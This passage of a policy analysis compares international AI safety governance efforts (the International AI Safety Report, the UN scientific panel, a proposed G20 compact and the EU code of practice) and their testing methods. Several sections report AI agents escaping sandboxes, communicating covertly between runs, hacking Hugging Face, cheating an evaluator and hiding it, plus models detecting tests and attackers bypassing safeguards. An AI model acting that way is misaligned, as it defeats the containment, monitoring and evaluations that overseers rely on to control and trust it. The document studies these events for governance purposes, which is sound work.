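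Those 18 companies include eight of the twelve developers whose safety frameworks the edition describes, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Developers know their own tests best, so leaving them out would probably have led to mistakes. But they have an interest in gentle wording, and readers cannot tell from the text which comments changed it.

The secretariat organises the reviews and collects the panel's comments. In 2026 it had nine people from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British government has agreed to keep providing a secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international host for the Report, and the Crown owns the copyright.

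The UK government states that there was "no industry or government influence" over the January 2025 edition. That seems right about who made the final decisions, but it is too strong for the whole process. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the Chair on whom to appoint as writers and coordinates the edits that follow the panel's comments. This gives its officials some influence without a vote, although there is no sign that they have misused it.

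### Footnotes in place of vetoes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produces the best-known reviews of this kind. Scientists write its long reports, but governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The UK government cited the IPCC as an inspiration when it announced the Report's rules, but those rules do not include line-by-line approval.

The 2026 edition reports that several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a government with a large AI industry objected to that sentence in an IPCC-style session, the authors would have to find wording the government accepted or drop the sentence. In the Report's process, the government's nominee could argue for a change and might persuade the writers if the evidence were weak, but could get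 at most a footnote if the Chair were not persuaded.

The disadvantage is that governments commit themselves to very little. Their nominees only comment on drafts, so a government can disown the result more easily than if it had publicly approved the wording. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for a summary of evidence, but it would be less so for a method that governments are supposed to make companies follow.

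### What the 2026 edition says about tests

Sections 3.1 and 3.2 of the 2026 edition, on the difficulties of managing risk and the practices in use, are the closest it comes to a risk method. Bengio and colleagues are rather pessimistic about testing before release. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Good scores are also a poor guide to behaviour in use. In one study, fine-tuning models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but hardly changed their benchmark scores.

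A shared method would not solve that second problem. If every developer ran the same benchmark the same way, their scores would be comparable, but the warm models in the study would still have looked as safe as the originals. It would also do little about models that detect a test and change their behaviour, which Bengio and colleagues say is becoming more common. Two developers could follow identical instructions and get misleading results because one model detected the test more often than the other.

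Red teaming can be adapted to each system, but this makes its results harder to compare. They depend on who is on the team, its instructions, how many rounds of attack it tries and which tools the model can use. Some researchers question whether red teaming gives reproducible results at all. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low, especially if the team had little time or access.

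The number of attempts matters for safeguards too. The Report's November 2025 update, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reports that sophisticated attackers can bypass safeguards about half the time when they get ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be just under 7%. Real attempts are not independent, so the conversion is rough.

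### Thresholds, numbers and safety cases

The edition's main contribution on thresholds is a table of twelve company frameworks. Comparing its rows shows that even when companies use the same word, they mean different things by it.

| Developer | Label | What the developer does at that level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Requires security controls and safeguards |
| Microsoft | High | Requires further review and mitigations |
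| Meta | High | Does not release the model |
| Naver | High risk | Does not deploy the system |

The table shows that a reader who learns only that a model is "high risk" cannot tell whether the developer may release it. It does not show that Meta is stricter than OpenAI, because the companies also define "high" differently. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

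The International AI Safety Report gives few numbers in these two sections. It confirms that developers' frameworks typically lack quantitative risk thresholds, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method for estimating how likely an accident is, appears in one row of a table, which mentions that researchers have adapted it for advanced AI but gives no results. Neither section estimates the probability of any catastrophe. In a foreword to the edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, likewise describes the world's risk management frameworks as immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks".

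The edition treats safety cases just as briefly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular setting. Developers' frameworks commonly require them to produce either a safety case or an analysis of the remaining risk after they add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues present no evidence on how often a safety case would catch a dangerous model.

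The International AI Safety Report lists many evidence gaps, including how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks, how well safeguards work in practice, and whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. An earlier study of such commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly, and there are no standardised external audits of companies' safety frameworks. A future keeper of shared methods could use the list to see which parts of a method would rest on evidence and which would be guesses.

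### What the Report does not do

The Report does not recommend policy, set a method or rate developers. The 2024 rules already banned policy recommendations. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call their discussion of risk management "descriptive" and say that policy recommendations are outside its scope.

Section 3.2 lists 37 practices in four alphabetical tables, each with a warning that not every method will suit every developer. Fishbone diagrams, which are used to trace the causes of an incident and which researchers have only proposed for AI, appear a few rows above threat modelling, which several leading developers use. The section gives no instructions for choosing among the methods or for deciding how many attempts developers A and B should allow.

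The table of company frameworks has no grades either, although the report's contributors had the expertise to assign them. Malcolm Murray, who led one of the edition's chapters, co-authored the SaferAI study that scored the same companies.

### Two editions and two updates

An interim version of the Report came out in May 2024, followed by two full editions, the second in 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Two shorter "key updates" came out in 2025 (Australian government, *First key update*, 2025; Australian government, *Second key update*, 2025). Bengio wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that these were added because AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace".

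| Publication | Date | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | – |
| First key update, on capabilities and risks | 15 October 2025 | 8.5 |
| Second key update, on safeguards and risk management | 25 November 2025 | 1.3 |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | 2.3 |

The version lag between the editions was 12.2 months. In that period, AI time horizons (the length of software task that the best systems complete half the time) would have grown tenfold, or 3.4 doublings, at METR's latest pace and nearly fourfold at the 2019–2025 pace. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the Report's leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, cite a study in which the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. That is at least 1.6 doublings in the seven months, a rate between those two paces, and all of this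 growth came before the first update.

Once the updates began, Bengio's team released three publications in 16 weeks. But by early December 2026, ten months after the second edition, the team does not appear to have published another update or announced a third edition. That gap is already longer than the one before the first update. At METR's latest pace, time horizons have grown about sevenfold since February. The second edition estimated that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. If reliable performance has improved at the same rate, that figure would now be over three hours.

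Some of the edition's details were out of date within weeks. Its table of frameworks describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 replaced 21 days after the edition came out.

Later events have also made a finding about sandboxing out of date. Sandboxing means confining an AI agent to an environment from which it cannot affect the outside world. In February, Bengio and colleagues called this an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do, and the only drawback they listed was that it also limits the tasks the agent can perform. In August, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In September, Bengio told governments in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security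 Council* that agents had escaped their containment and tried to evade detection.

A working sandbox still limits harm, so the February statement was not exactly wrong. But it did not warn that developers' sandboxes might fail, so a developer that used the edition as a manual would have had no reason to test its own sandbox.

### China stayed and the United States left

The Report has the broadest government membership of the three efforts. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, represents China on its panel, while China is not in the Network and Chinese companies cannot report through the OECD framework. The panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, last updated on 4 July 2025, has 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The US nominee on that list was a lawyer from the Commerce Department. An adviser to the commerce secretary had been on the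 first panel, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

The 2026 edition lists 29 countries and the same three organisations, with only the United States missing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) also gives the figure of 29 nations. The second key update listed 30 in late November 2025, so the list seems to have changed in the ten weeks before publication.

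Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for an explanation, so it is unclear whether the government objected to the content or wanted to avoid another international commitment. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, which makes the second explanation plausible. But it stayed in the Network, so it did not abandon all international work on AI testing.

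The American departure tested the Report's rules. If governments had to approve the text line by line, the United States could have demanded changes or blocked it. Instead, the other 29 countries' nominees stayed on and the edition appeared on schedule for the summit in India. The writers still heard from American developers, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the draft. But a government that leaves is unlikely to tell its companies to follow the Report's advice, and this would matter far more if the advice were a method that companies had to apply.

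### Independence and the choice of scope

Having experts write the report is one way around a consensus rule, and it seems to have worked for the findings. But the least ambitious members may instead have limited which subjects the report covers. The January 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped those four subjects and narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

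Bengio's foreword attributes the decision to "extensive consultation" but does not identify who was consulted. It argues that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report would complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. Both reasons are sensible, but some governments may also have found bias and copyright awkward, and the team may have wanted to keep their support.

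There is little evidence for that. The narrowing did not keep the United States on the panel. It also left in the subjects most threatening to frontier developers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, along with effects on jobs and personal autonomy. A government that wanted to protect its AI companies would have had more reason to remove those than to remove environmental effects. The 2026 scope is an improvement for anyone estimating catastrophic risk, because more of the edition deals with the relevant harms.

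The older limit on policy recommendations is a better candidate. The UK published it before the writers produced a first draft, and it rules out the matters governments would be most likely to veto, such as how much risk is acceptable. A reluctant government does not need to block a risk threshold, because the writers may not propose one. The limit may simply follow scientific custom, as the IPCC also avoids prescribing policy. Independence has protected the Report's answers to the questions it covers, but governments had already excluded the hardest question, whatever their motive.

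### Whether to add a methods annex

The Report could come closer to being a keeper of shared methods if it had a methods annex, a numbered document that specified how to run and report certain tests. The annex would be published with each edition and revised in the key updates. For hacking, it might require ten attempts at each task, set a minimum effort for elicitation, and have evaluators publish the result of every attempt so that others could recalculate the score.

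The best argument for an annex is that the Report's rules already let the Chair settle disputes, such as whether to allow one attempt or five, and record the objections. The OECD would need the G7's support to do the same, and the Network's guidance leaves the choice to each evaluator. The annex would also reach nominees from China. The team published its two key updates 41 days apart, which suggests it can revise a text quickly when it wants to. Another argument comes from Bengio and colleagues, who write that limited standardisation makes it harder to assess how companies manage risk.

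Opponents of using the Report to set shared testing methods can object that its mandate excludes policy recommendations. Prescribing how to test is close to making a policy recommendation, and also setting thresholds would clearly be making one. Governments that accepted the Report because it didn't recommend policy might withdraw their nominees.

An annex would also be hard to staff. It would need permanent staff to answer questions and correct errors between editions, but the Chair appoints writers for each edition, and they review other people's research rather than run tests as the Network's members do. Developers employ many of the people best qualified for the work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for the UN's panel, addresses a similar difficulty: it would allow at most three experts with industry ties in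 each working group.

The Chair's power to settle disputes becomes a weakness if companies are bound by the decisions. Bengio told the Security Council that the companies building the most powerful systems "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the risks they admit. That may well be true, but a developer whose model failed a test could use the remark to argue that the keeper was biased. Readers of a literature review can check its references and judge for themselves, but a company under a binding method would want to be able to appeal to someone other than the Chair.

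A more basic criticism of the first edition concerns what a method should measure. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe criticizes the report for dealing mainly with technical ways of reducing risk, and argues that reliability is related to safety but is not the same thing. For example, a model that answers chemistry questions correctly every time is reliable, but its safety depends on who is asking and what controls surround it. An annex of settings for model tests would add to the imbalance Dobbe describes.

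The 2026 edition, which had Dobbe as one of its informal reviewers, partly addresses this. It includes system safety analysis, a method for finding hazards in how models, people and organisations interact, and has sections on incident reporting, company leadership and the resilience of society. But system safety is one of 14 entries in the table on analysing risk, and most of the evidence on testing still concerns models.

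The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe can support either side. They warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and that waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. An annex written in February 2026 might well have treated sandboxing as a dependable safeguard, and developers would have followed it into the summer. But an annex with a version number and a named editor could have been corrected in August, whereas the report's February text remains unchanged.

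A limited annex would avoid most of these objections. It would specify what evaluators must disclose about a result, including the number of attempts, the tools, the effort put into elicitation and any signs that the model recognised the test. It would leave thresholds to governments. The writers could apply it first to the studies they cite, which would require no company's cooperation and would show readers how few published results are comparable. Bengio's team would still need to update it on a steadier schedule than three publications in 16 weeks followed by ten months without one.

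## The United Nations scientific panel and the proposed G20 compact

Twenty-nine countries have nominees on the International AI Safety Report's panel. The UN Panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, has its mandate from the General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members sit. If wide membership slows international bodies, the UN Panel is likely to be slow. Unlike the two panels' reports, the "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree through the G20 in 2027 would require governments to accept the wording themselves.

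### Forty experts and one recorded vote

The General Assembly created the Panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss policy. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States did not call for a vote on it, though it did so that day on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

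More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Two UN agencies (the ITU and UNESCO) and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General recommended a list, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list at once. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. Members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029.

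By February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, the United States had turned against the Panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States requested a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

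The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, so the objection makes most sense as opposition to the UN having any role in AI. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert's links with state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

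Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the list. Because the list went to a vote, the Panel was able to begin work, with two American members who hold their seats regardless of their government's view of the Panel. But the vote did not win over the US government, whose companies a shared risk method would most need to cover.

### Measurement in the preliminary report

The members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after their terms began and days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists six obstacles to measuring AI. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and largely choose what data to share with governments. Models can memorise published answers, and they score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests. They can deceive the people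 testing them and may recognise that they are being tested. Existing methods are also poor at assessing agents that use tools to carry out long tasks.

The Panel also describes three partial remedies. Testers can have a model carry out tasks in a working environment instead of answering fixed questions, but few organisations have paid to build such environments. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, although for a closed model they need deeper access from the company. Developers and outsiders can track how a system behaves after release, but there is no common standard for analysing usage without compromising privacy.

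The most useful point for anyone designing a risk method is that evaluators should test the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, not just the model. The Network's guidance, completed in the same month, does not cover agents. Testing whole systems would make results more relevant but harder to compare, because two companies that give the same model different tools would need separate results.

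The Panel observes that developers set their own risk thresholds without standardised evaluation or outside verification, and that jurisdictions have "no comparable evaluation standards". It suggests that shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom and that the UN could help coordinate them. But it does not propose a common method or a body to maintain one, and it does not specify a test, a number of attempts or a threshold.

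Much of this follows from the mandate, which requires the Panel's work to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The General Assembly also excluded military uses of AI, so the Panel leaves out military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. It lists the size of the risk from non-state groups among the questions that scientists cannot yet answer with confidence. A keeper with the same limits could set a test of whether a model helps terrorists make a pathogen, but might have to avoid judging what the result means for a state weapons programme.

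The mandate could change, since the Panel writes that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The Assembly might ask it to draft a method for estimating risk, and a majority could approve the request over American objections. American developers would then have little reason to use the method unless their customers or other governments demanded it.

The preliminary report overlaps with the International AI Safety Report more than their separate mandates suggest. The Panel cites the 2026 edition for several central points, including that confidence in safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Bengio also has a leading role in both, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

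Some of the Panel's figures soon went out of date. It cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months, but by November METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, about ten months after the first, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. At METR's latest estimate, task length would double 2.8 times in those ten months. The resolution lets the Panel issue short thematic briefs between annual reports, and it did so within three months.

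### The breach at Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps in any of this.

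Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) reports that hundreds of AI agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The Brandt School's *The AI Agent that Escaped the Sandbox* explains that OpenAI was testing whether an agent could turn a software flaw into a working attack, and had switched off the standard safety guardrails for the test. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026).

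On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The members relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR, and wider research. OpenAI engaged METR to answer a specific set of questions, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR said explicitly that its review would not be a full search for root causes.

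The Panel also had no power to demand more. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting duty, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. If the companies had kept quiet, the Panel would have had far less to write about. A keeper that wanted to learn from such failures could not count on the next company to be as open.

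### What the Panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot count on being able to steer, restrict or shut down an autonomous AI system. In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three occurred together in a real system. The members concluded that stopping the agents this time gives no assurance that humans will keep control of more capable ones.

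The Panel considered two explanations. One is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The other, which the Panel considers more serious, is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. A week earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had presented their own account as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

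Each explanation would lead to a different method for estimating risk. If weak security was the main cause, evaluators should mostly attack the sandbox and check who is monitoring it. If training was the cause, they also need to measure what agents tend to do when they believe nobody will notice. The public evidence fits both explanations, since the agents broke rules and the barriers failed. A cautious keeper of shared methods would therefore require both kinds of test.

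The press release is less careful in places. It claims that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a broad conclusion to draw from an evaluation in which OpenAI had deliberately turned off some of the safeguards. The claim is fairer about containment, which OpenAI had intended to keep in place. The Panel itself describes a harm and how it might come about, but it does not state how large the risk is, and it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

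The brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but it contains no recommendations either. Its strongest argument for an international body is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Two days later, Bengio went further in a personal capacity, calling for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way of reporting them, licences for frontier AI and compulsory liability insurance. The common definition would be a natural responsibility for a keeper of shared methods. If one company counts every blocked attempt to leave a sandbox and another counts only successful break-ins, their incident rates cannot be compared.

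### Ten weeks

Seventy days passed between the end of the intrusion and the brief.

| Response to the breach | Date in 2026 | Weeks after the intrusion ended |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses it | 16 July | 0.4 |
| OpenAI confirms that its agents were responsible | 21 July | 1.1 |
| METR publishes its investigation | 26 August | 6.3 |
| The UN Panel publishes its brief | 21 September | 10.0 |
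| A US Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | 30 September | 11.3 |

The Panel, which has 40 members from 37 countries, published its analysis nine days before METR's president testified at the Senate hearing (the written version is Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). This comparison makes the Panel look a little faster than it was, because the FBI was already involved in July. But the Panel also produced its brief quickly compared with smaller bodies. The OECD took 15.7 months to replace its questionnaire, and the Network's ten members took 20 months to produce their first guidance. At METR's latest pace, ten weeks is about two-thirds of a doubling.

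Wide membership did not slow this work, probably because no government had to approve it. The UN secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work, and the findings need no UN approval. Setting up the Panel did require governments, and it took five and a half months from the resolution to the start of the members' terms, more than twice as long as the brief took. Speed seems to depend more on how many parties can block a text than on how many countries its authors come from.

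The brief is one case, and an easy one in some respects. Others had already gathered the evidence, and METR's investigation was available almost four weeks before the brief came out. The members made no recommendations and released an unedited version. The Panel has not tried anything like writing a risk method, which would involve trials in several laboratories and disputes with companies whose products might fail.

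It would also face harder questions about its independence. Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The brief is critical of OpenAI and shows no obvious favouritism, but a developer that failed a test would have good reason to object if the people who wrote the test had links to a rival's funders.

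### Britain's Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in September that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, and presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the plan and set out its four "guardrails" (Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to feel confident that AI is a force for good.

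The announcement does not assign anyone a method for estimating risk. The independent checks come closest to doing so, but Burnham has not specified who the experts would be, what access they would have or how they would measure anything. Two experts could use different numbers of attempts, as developers A and B did, and both would satisfy the guardrail. The announcement also leaves open how much risk is too much.

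The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. These could supply some of what is missing, but they would also give one government's institute more influence over how the world tests AI, since it already has a central role in the Network and in the Report's secretariat. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help those without testers of their own but could leave them dependent on British methods.

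Governments can agree to the first guardrail, that humans must always keep control, but no current test would show that a developer has met it. In its own assessment, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

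### Other governments' reactions

The clearest account of other governments' positions in the first days after the announcement was Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. It describes American reservations and Chinese ambitions that Britain will have to reconcile, as well as pressure from technology companies. According to the summary, Britain's first task is to secure consensus on technical standards for advanced AI.

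The G20 takes decisions by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so its least ambitious member can limit what it agrees. An earlier G20 document, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), was issued in North Carolina on 2 September during the American presidency. It begins with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress, which suggests that members find these subjects easy to accept. Britain could instead gather a smaller group of willing countries, but that would achieve much less without the United States.

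Britain will seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). A reluctant G20 member could therefore delay British law as well as the compact.

If leaders adopted the compact a year after Burnham's announcement, AI time horizons would have grown about tenfold by then at the latest pace METR has estimated. A list of tests would probably be outdated, though four broad principles could still apply. The compact would do more to make risk estimates comparable if it named a body to maintain the shared methods and let that body issue new versions without G20 approval. Governments would still have to reach consensus once, on the mandate, as they did in the General Assembly in August 2025.

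## Rules written by one jurisdiction: the EU code of practice and the US accord

Britain needs every G20 member to accept its compact. A jurisdiction with a large market can instead write a method on its own, bind the developers that sell there, and count on them to use it worldwide because testing a model twice is expensive. The European Union has gone furthest with this approach, through a code of practice that supports its AI Act. The United States has a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies.

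The EU has 27 member governments, so it could have faced the least-ambitious-member problem itself, but it delegated the drafting. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then confirmed it as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Bengio, one of the chairs, has also helped to lead work on the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's reports.

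### From a list of risks to a decision

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its ten commitments together cover every part of a risk method.

A developer starts by identifying "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers. It must also look for others. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity.

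The developer then compares the result with the acceptance criteria already set in its safety framework. These are normally risk tiers, which must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must leave a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again.

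Finally, the developer has to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale.

### Three standards for a test

Appendix 3 of the code requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is accurate within the test itself. A developer can show it with large samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, careful reading of transcripts, and checks that the model did not train on the questions. The Network's 2024 maths test fell short on internal validity because a token limit cut off correct answers.

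External validity means that the result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. The developer might document how the test environment differs from the real world. Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

All three describe the quality of a single result, so two developers could meet them with entirely different tests, and their scores would not be comparable. The appendix also leaves out much of the detail a tester needs. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives advice on the same three properties at four stages of a test, from design to documentation, but developers do not have to follow it.

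The appendix sets firmer requirements for resources. Developers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers in their scenario could, and test it with tools that match those it will have in ordinary use. Testers need enough time, and the code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already qualified as safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable.

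### How much the code settles

| Part of a risk method | What the code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the harm | Four compulsory risks | The scenarios and any further risks |
| Test | Standards of rigour, and outside testers in most cases | The tasks |
| Elicitation | At least as good as the relevant attackers' | Prompts, tools and computing budget |
| Scoring | The AI Office must learn how it was done | The scoring rule, including the number of attempts |
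| Threshold | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | Where the tiers lie |
| Overall judgement | An estimate of probability and severity, plus a safety margin | Words or numbers, and how much risk is acceptable |

Developer A, which allows one attempt, and Developer B, which allows five, could both comply. The rule on matching attackers narrows their choice, since several attempts are a better match for a scenario in which the attacker can retry unnoticed. But each developer writes its own scenarios. Each may also express its estimate as "moderate" or "critical" without a number, which gives a lot of latitude to companies that have barely defined how much risk they tolerate.

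For protecting models against theft, the drafters define a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They give no similarly specific definition for testing. By March 2025 they had also decided against performance indicators. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains none, tells readers not to expect any in the final text, and has tighter reporting commitments instead.

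Much of the code relies on the phrase "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. This is a clever way to deal with version lag, because developers' duties rise as testing improves, without changes to the text. But it also makes results harder to compare, since a developer that tested a model in 2025 and another that tested one in 2026 can both meet the standard with different methods. Someone also has to decide what the state of the art is at a given moment. In a dispute, that would be the AI Office in the first instance, which makes it more of a keeper of shared methods than the text alone suggests.

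### Powers and their first use

Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since then it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order corrective measures, according to the legal blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

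The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict sales in the EU and can fine a company just for refusing an information request, wherever the company is based. The bodies in the earlier sections have none of these powers.

The Commission began using these powers within about ten weeks. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, the AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use. The UN Panel, studying one of these incidents, had to rely largely on what the companies chose to disclose.

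As of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The code is broader, because its signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout development, including before a model goes on the market. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the Commission cannot enforce the developers' commitment to assess risks during testing, which is when these agents did their damage.

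### Reports that the public does not see

A Model Report must contain all the test results relevant to understanding the risk, along with how the developer elicited and scored them. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five is too few to find most faults. In Singapore's first run of the 2024 maths test, the model lost credit on about 6% of the problems because of measurement errors. Five random samples would have had a 28% chance of including at least one of those answers, and 50 samples a 96% chance. The AI Office can fix this weakness by asking for more samples.

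The Office may therefore be able to compare developers quite well. Outsiders cannot check this, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. Developers are also allowed to remove sensitive commercial information. The European Commission says that the Office has received information from developers since 2025 and held technical discussions with them about their practices, but this does not show that the developers' results are comparable.

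Developers' voluntary disclosures are not encouraging. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares public information on models from eight developers with the code's rule on elicitation. The entries are prose descriptions, such as a note that a developer used flexible token limits in hacking tests and reported some weapons-related results over five attempts. Developer B's scoring rule is therefore used in practice, but a reader has to search each company's documents to find out where. The comparison dates from November 2025, before the Commission could enforce anything, so practice may have improved since.

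### Who revises the code

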